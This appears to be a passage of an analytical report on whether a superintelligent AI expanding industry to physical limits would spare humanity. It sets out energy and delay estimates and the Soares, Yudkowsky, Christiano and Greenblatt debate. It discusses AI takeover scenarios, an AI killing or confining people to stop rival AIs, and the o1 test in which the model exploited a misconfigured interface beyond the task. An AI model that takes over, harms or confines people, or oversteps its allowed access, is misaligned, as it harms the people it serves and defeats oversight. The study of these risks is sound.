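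### Waste heat

Even a perfectly clean industry gives off heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth has to radiate it into space. About 174 PW of sunlight reaches the planet, which reflects 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 122 PW. A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate 1 per cent more, it therefore has to become only about a quarter of 1 per cent warmer:

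warming ≈ (T / 4) × (extra heat / absorbed sunlight)

Here T is 255 kelvin (K), the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space. If industry adds heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, the formula gives a warming of 255 / 4 × 0.01, or about 0.6 K (0.6°C). Energy use would reach that level, about 1.2 PW, after six doublings from today.

Hein and Rudelle use a slightly more detailed model, in which warming equals the extra heat divided by all the sunlight arriving at the Earth, times 114 K. For 1.2 PW, this gives 0.8 K, so the simple estimate is about right. For today's waste heat, it gives only 0.012 K.

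Both figures leave out climate feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Spread over the whole Earth, 1.2 PW is 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 4 watts per square metre and would eventually warm the world by around 3 °C. By the same ratio, 1.2 PW of waste heat would cause nearly 2 °C of warming once the feedbacks had acted and the oceans had warmed, which takes decades or longer. If industry then doubled again, the eventual warming from its waste heat would also double.

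How much heat energy use adds to the Earth depends greatly on the source. A solar panel turns some sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat when someone uses it, but that sunlight would have heated the ground anyway. The total therefore hardly changes, although a dark panel on pale desert sand does absorb light that the sand would have reflected. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of it is additional heat. Hein and Rudelle point out that the same is true of power that satellites collect in space and beam down, because most of that sunlight would have missed the Earth. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no heat directly, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), but it is unclear whether they could supply an exponentially growing industry.

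Nuclear power therefore removes the land limit but does not let industry grow much larger. Hein and Rudelle assume that the economy could not grow further once total warming reached 7 K, of which greenhouse gases account for 2 to 5 K. In their model, the remaining 2 to 5 K corresponds to 3.1 to 7.6 PW of added heat, or 7.4 to 8.7 doublings from today. A fusion-powered industry would thus reach a dangerous temperature at about the size at which a solar-powered one would run out of land. Using both sources fully would allow about one more doubling.

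Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could offset some of the heat. Reflecting 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would cancel 1.2 PW, but as industry's heat output kept doubling, the share would have to rise to 2 per cent, then 4, then 8, leaving less light for crops.

### How four models date the heat limit

Several authors have calculated when waste heat would stop growth altogether. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), finds the Earth's surface temperature from this equation:

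T = [(F(1 − α) + p₀eʳᵗ) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

F is the strength of sunlight, α is the share that the Earth reflects, and σ is the constant that links temperature to radiation. The term p₀eʳᵗ is human energy use after t years of growth at rate r, and 33 K is a fixed allowance for greenhouse gases. At Murphy's growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year, energy use grows tenfold each century, and the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He says this illustrates the absurdity of endless energy growth and is not a prediction.

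Abbot and Malani replace boiling with a more realistic limit, the runaway greenhouse, in which warming causes further warming until the oceans evaporate. In climate models, this happens when sunlight strengthens by between 10 and more than 21 per cent. Naudé asks what would happen if artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) raised economic growth to 35 per cent a year, with energy use rising 0.9 times as fast. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies the recent 15 per cent growth rate of AI's electricity demand to all energy use, although AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024.

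| Model | Yearly growth in energy use | Limit | Years to the limit | Doublings from 18 TW | Years at 1.2 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 2.3% | Surface at 100 °C | just over 400 | 14 | 17 |
| Abbot and Malani | 2.3% | Runaway greenhouse | about 300 | about 10 | 11–13 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 15% | Surface at 100 °C | 67 | 14 | 17 |
| Naudé | 31.5% | Surface at 100 °C | about 30 | 14 | 16 |

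The estimates range from 30 to more than 400 years, mostly because the models assume different growth rates. They nearly agree on the number of doublings. Naudé's paper also gives 26 years, but that figure comes from dividing by 35 per cent where his assumptions require 31.5. People would be in danger well before any of these limits. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) calculates that about 12 PW of added heat would warm the Earth by 7 K even without feedbacks. At Naudé's growth rate, that would happen after about 21 years.

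Whether energy use has to grow with the economy at all is a separate dispute. Abbot and Malani start from an identity:

power = population × income per person / output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54 per cent a year, income per person by 1.73 per cent and output per unit of energy by 1.2 per cent. Power use therefore grew by about 2.07 per cent a year. If population stopped growing and income per person grew by only 1.2 per cent a year, power use would not need to rise. In a fuller version of the model, researchers keep finding more productive methods, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Small changes in how quickly research gets harder move the heat limit from less than 100 years away to more than 1,000, or remove it.

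Murphy expects much less from efficiency. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He accepts that some spending, such as on art or counselling, uses few resources, but argues that if physical output stayed fixed while the economy grew tenfold each century, food and energy would shrink from half of all spending to 0.5 per cent in two hundred years. One rich person could then buy up the supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the price of necessities would stop falling and growth would end. Abbot and Malani reply that he applies physical arguments to GDP, which is not a physical quantity. For example, a new pill that prevents dementia can be worth a great deal and take almost no extra energy to make.

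Abbot and Malani's reply works for the economy as a whole, but it helps less with an industrial explosion, in which the stock of factories and robots keeps doubling. The best existing plants make iron or aluminium with only about twice the thermodynamic minimum of energy, so perfect efficiency would allow about one more doubling of output from the same energy. Abbot and Malani also assume that output keeps growing at its historical rate. AI might improve efficiency much faster than researchers have so far, but this would delay the limit in their model only if output growth did not speed up as well.

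Naudé barely considers either way out. He keeps the link between energy and GDP at 0.9 throughout, however much of the growth comes from software or medicine. On efficiency, he cites the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and argues that if computation doubles every two years, energy use must eventually follow. This is true in the long run, but if chips could become a thousand times more efficient, computation could double ten times, over twenty of his thirty years, without using more energy. His result is best read as what would happen if physical industry grew by about a third every year and ran on something other than sunlight collected on Earth.

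### Whether industry would move into space first

Industry might move into space before it reached any of these limits. Sunlight in space is about seven times as strong as the day-and-night average at a sunny site on the ground, and solar panels in space need no protection from rain. Abbot and Malani note that heat released off the planet would not warm it, though they leave space out of their calculations. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, call solar collection in space "the obvious next step", but they do not estimate how long it would take to build. They mention that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres. These would move some demand for electricity into orbit, but the factories that made them would still be on the ground.

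If each kilogram of panels, frames and radiators in orbit yields 100 watts, a supply of 1 PW would require launching roughly 10 billion tonnes from Earth. The launch fuel would take only about two months of that supply's output in energy. Launch capacity is a larger problem, because the world now launches a few thousand tonnes a year. Launching 10 billion tonnes in a single year would require about 21 doublings of that capacity, which would take 25 years at 1.2 years per doubling. Rocket factories could grow faster than the rest of industry for a while, as small sectors often do, but they would have to grow more than twice as fast to be ready before panels covered the land.

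Sending up a small set of factories that could reproduce from lunar or asteroid material would take far fewer launches. Engineers on Earth would first have to build and test rockets, robots, power plants and refineries that work in a vacuum, and chips would probably have to come from Earth for a long time. If the first lunar factories were a millionth the size of today's world industry, they would need 20 doublings to match it, which would take 24 years at 1.2 years per doubling. To match it in ten years, they would have to double every six months from the start.

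In the fastest case, industry would cover all land within four to eight months, roughly the time a spacecraft takes to reach Mars. However, industry could double every few weeks only after decades of engineering advances, and engineers could spend part of those decades preparing to build in space.

A more serious weakness is that an industry can expand into space and still keep growing on Earth. A company with factories on the Moon still gains from building another solar farm in France if the farm costs less than the same power elsewhere. Expansion into space helps people only if space becomes the cheaper place to build while there is still farmland left, or if somebody stops expansion on Earth. Governments could stop it at any time, and this would be easier once investors had somewhere else to invest.

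### Blocked sunlight and the dismantling of the planet

Large-scale industry in space would eventually create another danger, because collectors around the Sun could block light that now reaches the Earth. Once panels had covered the land, power use would have to double about 36 more times, from 6 PW, to reach the Sun's whole output. At 1.2 years per doubling, this would take more than four decades.

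The effect on the Earth would depend on where the collectors were. A band of collectors in the plane of the Earth's orbit might block 10 per cent of the planet's sunlight and radiate heat in all directions, so little of that heat would reach the Earth. By the formula for waste heat, the Earth would cool by about 6.4 K before feedbacks, which is comparable to an ice age. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would eventually release as much energy as the Sun does now, but as infrared radiation. The Earth might then stay fairly warm but become too dark for plants. Builders could avoid both outcomes by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

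An industry might eventually take the Earth itself apart for raw material. Overcoming the planet's gravity to do this would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. Solar panels covering all land, producing 6 PW, would need more than a billion years to supply that much energy, but the Sun emits it in about a week. Dismantling the Earth would therefore be practical only for an industry that already controlled a large part of the Sun's output. Asteroids and Mercury would be much easier to take apart because their gravity is weaker.

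## How much it would cost to spare people

The share of its resources an industry would give up to spare people depends on what they receive and how large the industry is at the time. An industry that controlled most of the Sun's output could feed everyone on Earth with a tiny fraction of its energy. If the industry were still confined to the Earth's surface, people and their farms would occupy a large share of what it could use.

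### Food and farmland

A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. For eight billion people this comes to 0.8 TW, about 4 per cent of the 18 TW the world now uses. Binder estimates that solar panels on all land could supply at most 6 PW. An industry that drew that much power could supply 0.8 TW with 1/7,500 of its output.

Farming takes up far more than this. In 2023 farms covered 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025). Solar panels on the same area, at 40 watts per square metre, would supply about 1.9 PW. If an industry that could otherwise cover all land left the farms alone, it would give up nearly a third of its power, or about 2,400 times the energy in the food people need.

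The gap is wide because plants store only a little of the sunlight that falls on them, and livestock use up most of the energy in their feed. People could narrow it by eating less meat, since two-thirds of farmland is meadow and pasture. Cropland per person is already shrinking, and fell by about 20 per cent between 2001 and 2023, to 0.19 hectares, while FAO found that the value of farm output per hectare rose by more than 60 per cent.

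Indoor farms could save much more land. Assuming that crops under lamps turn 1.5 per cent of the electricity into food energy, feeding everyone would take 53 TW. Solar panels on about 1 per cent of the land could supply that. But an industry that doubled every 1.2 years would go from covering a sixth of the land to all of it in about three years, which is very little time to build indoor farms for eight billion people.

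Once industry had spread through the solar system, sparing today's farmland would barely reduce its energy supply. The same 1.9 PW is only about one part in 200 billion of the Sun's output. But at 1.2 years per doubling, industry would need more than four decades to grow that large after covering the land. People would first have to get through the period when sparing their farms would reduce industry's energy supply by a much larger fraction.

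### The share at four sizes of industry

People might keep more than their farms. The most generous option is to leave the living Earth as it is, with its forests, oceans and weather. For this option, the table lists all the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 174 PW.

It would take fewer resources to move people into enclosed habitats, which are sealed buildings or space stations with their own air, water and food. The table uses a figure of 10 kilowatts per person, or 80 terawatts in all. Growing food under lamps would take nearly 7 of those kilowatts. The remaining 3 are more than the 2.25 kilowatts the average person now uses for everything.

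The option that would use the least power is to keep people only as emulations, computer programs that reproduce the workings of particular people's brains. Nobody can make one yet. If computers were as efficient as the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, eight billion emulations would need 0.16 TW, the figure in the table. Today's chips might need far more than that, and future ones might need less.

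The two largest comparisons come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the starlight of the reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The reachable universe is the set of galaxies, about 20 billion by Ord's count, that a civilisation starting from Earth could still reach despite cosmic expansion.

| What people keep | Power needed | Today's industry (18 TW) | Industry covering the land (6 PW) | The Sun's output | The reachable universe |
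|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The living Earth as it is | 174 PW of sunlight | 10,000 times its supply | 29 times its supply | 1 part in 2 billion | 1 part in 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Enclosed habitats | 80 TW | 4.4 times its supply | 1 part in 75 | 1 part in 5 trillion | 1 part in 5 × 10³² |
| Emulations only | 0.16 TW | 1 part in 110 | 1 part in 37,500 | 1 part in 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 2.5 × 10³⁵ |

The first row counts natural sunlight, which industry only has to leave alone, not generate. Industry mostly does so today because it uses so little land. Once it could cover the rest, preserving the living Earth would mean giving up nearly all the solar power that industry could still gain on land. Enclosed habitats would take 1.3 per cent of the power supply of an industry that covered the land, but today's industry could not power them at all.

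The 6 PW figure is uncertain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, which would be 54 PW if the starting point is 18 TW. By Binder's figures, only about 30 PW of sunlight reaches the land, so an industry of that size would also have to cover much of the sea. The habitats would then take 1/675 of the total. A ninefold error matters here, but it would make little difference in the last two columns, where the shares are already minute.

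Measuring by energy also leaves out the Earth's value as building material. The Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets, so an industry that spared it would give up half of the nearest large supply. This would matter only to an industry that had already used up easier sources such as the asteroids and Mercury.

### Why delay costs more than land or energy

In the last column, sparing the living Earth appears to require giving up almost nothing, but the column leaves out delay. An industry that works around people may grow more slowly at first. That would delay everything it does afterwards, including launching spacecraft to other galaxies, and some of those galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

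Space between distant galaxies is expanding ever faster, so a signal or spacecraft that sets out too late can never catch up with some of them. Ord calculates that light leaving the Earth now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, measured by their present distance. This radius shrinks by about one light year per year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

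share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A one-month delay therefore loses roughly one part in 66 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. That share is tiny, but still about 10¹⁸ times that of the Earth's sunlight.

The result hardly depends on how fast the spacecraft are. At a tenth of the speed of light they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the proportion lost each year would stay about the same. The result also doesn't depend much on whether the AI system leaves the solar system. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a system that stayed would lose about one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining output by starting a month late.

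*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that this relative loss is what matters, and that it gives humanity no reason to rush. It estimates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable universe, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, or the venture that much more likely to succeed. For this reason, an AI planning the same expansion might well spend months working on its spacecraft, and sparing people during those months would lose it little more.

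The loss looks very different when measured in stars, since a quarter of a galaxy contains between ten billion and a trillion of them, going by Ord's range for the reachable universe. An AI system with linear preferences values each additional star as much as the last, so it would value those stars just as much even if it owned billions of other galaxies. It would spare people only if it valued doing so more than a quarter of a galaxy.

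These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion stays constant. Ord cautions that this model is not settled and that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion were not accelerating, galaxies would not become unreachable in this way, and delay would forfeit fewer resources.

### Is a month the right estimate?

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. He thought that keeping the Earth liveable would slow the fastest possible development by closer to a month than a year. He suggested that the delay would be hours or days if growth were much faster, as people like Soares expect. For scale, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

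Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give similar figures. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Protecting the Earth from catastrophic damage would take more resources, but probably still under a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth, or less.

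Ord's rate of loss can be used to check these numbers against each other. At that rate, a delay of five and a half years loses a billionth of the reachable universe, and a delay of two days loses a trillionth. Christiano's month is well within his range, and Greenblatt's estimate for the Earth holds if protecting it causes a delay of less than five and a half years. The weak point is the length of the delay, which Christiano and Greenblatt both estimate without showing a calculation.

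A rough calculation is possible. If industry grows exponentially and loses a share *f* of its capacity to people when the constraint begins to matter, the time it needs to make up the loss is:

delay = doubling time × log₂ (1 / (1 − f))

If industry covered all land except the farms, and expanded into space at a rate proportional to its size on Earth, sparing the farms would reduce its possible power by nearly a third and delay it by 0.56 doubling times. That is eight months if it doubles every 1.2 years, but only 8 to 16 days if it doubles every two to four weeks. Enclosed habitats would delay it by about eight days at the slower rate and less than a day at the faster one, not counting the time needed to build them and move people in.

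Preserving most of the living Earth is harder. If industry had to stay on 1 per cent of the land, it could be set back by up to 6.6 doublings, or eight years at the slower growth rate and three to six months at the faster one. The delay would be shorter if a few small factories on the Moon could copy themselves, because expansion into space would then depend much less on the size of industry on Earth.

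A month is therefore a reasonable estimate if industry is already doubling every few weeks when it runs out of room, or if people move indoors. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, doubling that fast requires decades of engineering advances. Very capable AI systems might make those advances much sooner, but nobody knows how much. If they did not, sparing the Earth would probably take years.

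Over the very long run, an eight-year delay makes little difference. It would put about one part in 690 million of the reachable universe out of reach, only slightly more than Greenblatt's billionth. The loss would still be small if people received far more. Suppose half of all output went to people, so that industry doubled every 20 months, as Binder calculates, instead of roughly every 12. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, so people could receive their half for more than 70 years, and industry would reach that level about 30 years late. The loss would be about one part in 190 million.

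Soares points out that an AI that left life alone would also forgo the energy stored in plants and animals. He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning all life on land would then yield as much energy as panels of Binder's design covering that land would produce in 50 days. An AI with no concern for living things would have a reason to take this energy, provided that harvesting it used less energy than it gave. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error, and for an industry in space it would be, since the Sun emits as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

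All these estimates assume that the AI is patient. Redwood Research notes that some AI systems might value resources much less if they have to wait for them. If an AI discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 per cent of all value, nearly 300 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. Greenblatt adds that impatient systems would gain less from a takeover and would be more likely to accept deals with people. An AI could also lose a great deal by waiting a month if it were racing against rivals that did not wait.

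### Guarding people and giving them a good life

The estimates cover the resources people use and the time lost working around them, but not the threat that living people could pose. Soares argues in his post that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them well enough to detect and stop every attempt, especially if they tried to evade the monitoring.

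A commenter replied that several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If a guard needed 20 watts of computing, as a human brain does, five guards per person would need another 0.8 TW. This would add only 1 per cent to the energy needed for the enclosed habitats, though robots and cameras would add more. The reply is much more convincing for an industry with abundant computers and robots than for an AI system that has only just taken power and has few of either.

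The larger loss may come from the risk that the guards fail. Suppose leaving people alive creates a one-in-a-million chance that they build a rival AI which takes everything. The expected loss is a millionth of all resources, about 66,000 times the loss from a month's delay. The risk would have to be under one in 66 billion for the expected loss to be smaller than the loss from the delay. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could push the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He may be right, but he gives no argument for such a precise level of safety, and the claim that sparing people would sacrifice few resources depends on that level of safety at least as much as on the length of the delay.

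An AI could reduce this risk by giving people less freedom. It could keep them away from computers or house them in habitats where it controlled every door. Emulations would be even easier to guard, since they would run on the AI's own machines. An AI that kept people alive with few resources and little risk would therefore probably confine them.

Making people materially comfortable would add little to the resources needed to spare them. According to Binder, giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, it would reach 180 TW, which is 3 per cent of the energy supply of an industry covering Earth's land and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

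All the figures so far are for a fixed population of eight billion, and a growing population would eventually need far more resources. If the number of people in enclosed habitats grew by 1 per cent a year, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 3,000 years. Anyone who promised to look after people and all their descendants would have to limit their numbers, keep finding new stars for them, or accept that they would need more than a small share of the available resources.

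Some forms of survival might not count as sparing people. Greenblatt considers turning a person into an emulation without their consent to be killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection. His estimate of a trillionth therefore applies only to people who would accept being emulated. Others would need a habitat or the Earth, which would take more resources.

Soares accepts that people might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in a zoo kept by aliens, but he considers this unimportant compared with losing everything else humanity could have done with the universe. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For those people, a small provision that kept them alive would be worth a great deal. Even a tiny share could be much larger than an asteroid or a zoo,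 since a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies.

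## Whether an AI would pay even a very small cost

Sparing people might take less than a billionth of the resources an AI system could ever obtain, but the system would still need a reason to give up that share. Writers on both sides mostly accept that the share is small. They disagree about what AI systems will want and how much a very weak preference would influence a system with many other things to do.

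### The billionaire and the 77 dollars

In 2024 Yudkowsky answered a claim popular among people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AI systems would have no use for the Earth and would leave it alone. Yudkowsky compared the sunlight that reaches the Earth with the Sun's whole output. The Earth blocks a disc of light with the planet's own radius, R. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, sunlight has spread out over a sphere of radius d. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

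share = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI system that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky applied the same share to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he put at $170 billion, and got about $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, even though he would not miss the money.

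The comparison shows that a low price does not by itself give someone a reason to buy. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it, but we can infer very little from his wealth about whether he does. Yudkowsky adds that an AI system that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive, because their bodies use only a small fraction of the energy in the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

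An AI system might still have a motive to spare some sunlight for people. Critics pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.06 per cent of his wealth. That proportion is more than a million times the share of sunlight in question, so anyone who predicted that he would spare something for the less fortunate was right. Yudkowsky replies that rich people give to causes they have chosen. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random until he was bankrupt, he could fund only about two billion of the countless things that cost $77.

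The comparison is also imperfect because a stranger whom Arnault ignores carries on as before, whereas enclosing the Sun would affect people even if the AI system ignored them. The system might therefore be more likely to consider what happens to them, although it could do so and still not care.

### What an indifferent AI would do

Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one AI system wanting all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts. One of his reasons for expecting this is that companies want systems that can solve hard problems, and he thinks training AIs to do so makes them persistent. If an AI built by OpenAI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

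His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a badly configured control interface. It used this interface to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

This shows persistence at a task people had set, which is very different from wanting the Sun's whole output. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that moderation is easily lost. A lazy AI system might build an ambitious one to do its work. A system with a hundred different aims would also have reason to keep taking energy if more energy would always serve just one of them slightly better. As with Bostrom's paperclip maker, though, that reason holds only if taking more energy sacrifices nothing else the system values.

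In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a system with no feelings about people could mine both the Earth and the asteroids. Soares is replying to the many people who expect such a system to mine asteroids instead of the Earth because the asteroids offer more resources.

He adds that people have spared cows partly because nobody knows how to turn a cow's matter into anything more useful. If lab-grown meat became good enough, the number of cows might collapse, as it did for horses. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could make better use of human bodies, or of the land under them, would do so.

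Greenblatt agrees with this conclusion for a truly indifferent system with effectively all power. The dispute is about how likely such indifference is. Soares says getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making it pursue the aims its developers intend. He does not argue for this in the essay, which deals only with the indifferent case.

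### Concern left over from training

In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano argued that this was the question that mattered. He reasoned that an AI would gain so little from taking people's resources that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh it. Human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their wealth on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought an AI could easily acquire a similar concern for the civilisation that created it. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

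Part of his reasoning is that training probably produces messy preferences instead of one simple goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has 1,000 unrelated preferences, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of favouring human survival. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Training would be unlikely to remove such a preference if the preference hardly affected the AI's work. But if preferences that people would hate are equally common, the same calculation gives a 63 per cent chance that the AI has at least one of them. Messy preferences make it likely that an AI has some interest in people, but not that the interest is kind.

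The behaviour of present systems offers some encouragement. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to be helpful and considerate. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares warned against relying on this, because small differences between what an AI does in training and what its developers want could become large once it is more capable. He compared this with human evolution. People evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet foods were nourishing, and later invented sweeteners with no calories.

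The comparison with diet cola is a good reason not to assume that a helpful chatbot would become a benevolent ruler. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot would lose all concern for people, since people who drink diet cola still like fruit. Christiano's argument requires only a trace of concern to remain.

*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved and how their minds work. Those details would probably differ in a mind very unlike a human's, and people might not recognise the result as kindness.

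Greenblatt notes that people give some weight to what other intelligent beings actually want. He thinks ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to leave AI systems with a little of this respect, which is narrower than kindness. A commenter objected that humans are only one example, and that minds formed in other conditions should have other desires. The commenter also asked why, if this respect came so easily, developers could not strengthen it and solve most of the problem.

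An AI's respect for people can be strong enough for it to give up a billionth of all resources for them but far too weak to stop it from taking power. Developers might therefore fail to prevent a takeover and still leave the AI with enough concern to keep people alive. This possibility does not show that developers will leave it with any such respect.

John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh the downsides of its actions. He writes that when present systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A more powerful system in that condition might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so. Levin names no particular experiments, and future systems may behave differently. But if he is right, the fact that an AI would give up little by sparing people offers them little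 protection.

### How strong the concern must be

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that even if an AI cares slightly about people, it does not necessarily follow that it would give them a slight share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and has no desire for variety, will buy only peaches rather than spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that values Earth slightly and galaxies greatly might choose a galaxy every time.

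The arithmetic depends on how the AI values its galaxies. Suppose that sparing people would lose it one galaxy. If it has linear preferences, each galaxy might be worth 1 and human survival 0.001:

U = G + 0.001 if people survive

Here U is the AI's total satisfaction and G is the number of galaxies it holds. Sparing people always adds 0.001 to U and subtracts 1, whether the AI holds 20 galaxies or 20 billion.

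An AI could instead care about proportional changes in its wealth. A logarithm represents this, because losing 1 per cent of the galaxies then always counts for about the same amount:

U = ln G + 0.000000001 if people survive

Giving up one galaxy matters a good deal to this AI if it has 20, but hardly at all if it has 20 billion. So it will spare people once it has enough galaxies, even though it values human survival at only a billionth of a point.

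| How the AI values galaxies | Galaxies it could have | Value lost with one galaxy | Value of sparing people | Does it spare them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts the same | 20 | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| Each counts the same | 20 billion | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| In proportion to its wealth | 20 | 0.05 | 1 billionth | No |
| In proportion to its wealth | 20 billion | 0.05 billionths | 1 billionth | Yes |

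The Arnault comparison leaves out why the size of the universe matters. A large universe cannot make an AI wish to spare people, but if the amount the AI would give up for them grows in proportion to its wealth, a very weak wish is enough.

Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming this kind of diminishing value or a taste for variety. He uses "small motivation" to mean one strong enough for the AI to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks people have concerns like this. Even those who try to do the most good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about existing people and not just about how the universe ends up.

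He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people. To such an AI, people are just using some of the matter it started with. The commenter remained unconvinced, and thought that caring in proportion to wealth suited humans better than AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward.

Greenblatt's definition clarifies his position but does not settle the dispute. Under this definition, an AI that slightly likes people but has linear preferences does not count as having a small motivation. His estimate that AI systems would probably have such a motivation must therefore allow for the chance that their preferences are linear.

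One reader of the notes on Redwood Research's blog imagined an AI with linear preferences that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it can use for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would cancel out the gain from eight million stars, and the reader thought this AI would accept slower growth to keep people alive. But by Ord's figures, a month's delay loses at least ten billion stars, so the AI would accept a delay of at most about half an hour.

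An AI might also fail to act on a preference that it expresses. The commenter on slight caring used a simple model in which the chance of an AI picking an option is proportional to *e* raised to the option's value, so it sometimes picks the option it values less. If the AI values replacing the Earth two points more than preserving it, it still chooses preservation about 12 per cent of the time. If preservation requires the same choice at each of ten stages of a plan, the chance falls to about six in ten billion. Asking a present-day model whether it would preserve humanity is closer to testing the single choice than the long plan.

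Greenblatt also worries that an AI might neglect its very low priorities. Human organisations are bad at acting on minor wishes that have little to do with their main work, even when these would take few resources, because someone has to organise each one. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might manage this better. He still finds it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would know it had a slight wish to keep people alive and never get around to acting on it.

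### Whether people would survive unchanged

An AI with a slight interest in people might try to improve them. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build its own optimised version. He compares this to people who want to preserve the natural world, some of whom might also redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals if they had the power. Many existing creatures might not survive that change, even if nature did in a sense.

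A commenter on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* who disagreed with him summed up his view with an example about fish. People might spend a billionth of their resources on helping fish, but the fish would find the future people made for them objectionable if they could see it. The reader on Redwood Research's blog imagined a worse case in which an AI fills computers with crude copies of people that praise its work day and night.

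Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously. He would count people as dead if an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of the AI, or changed people beyond recognition without their informed consent. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

He also asked his critics whether humans would kill aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, or do anything else as bad to them. One commenter replied with a hypothetical planet of conscious beings whose morality tells them to build a superintelligent paperclip maker and let it turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention.

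The example shows that respect for other beings' wishes has limits, but people may not be in the same position as those aliens. Most people want to go on living with their families, and an AI could let them do so without giving up much. The danger is greatest if the AI values some feature of people, such as their smiles or their approval, that it could produce more efficiently without them.

### Payment from distant powers

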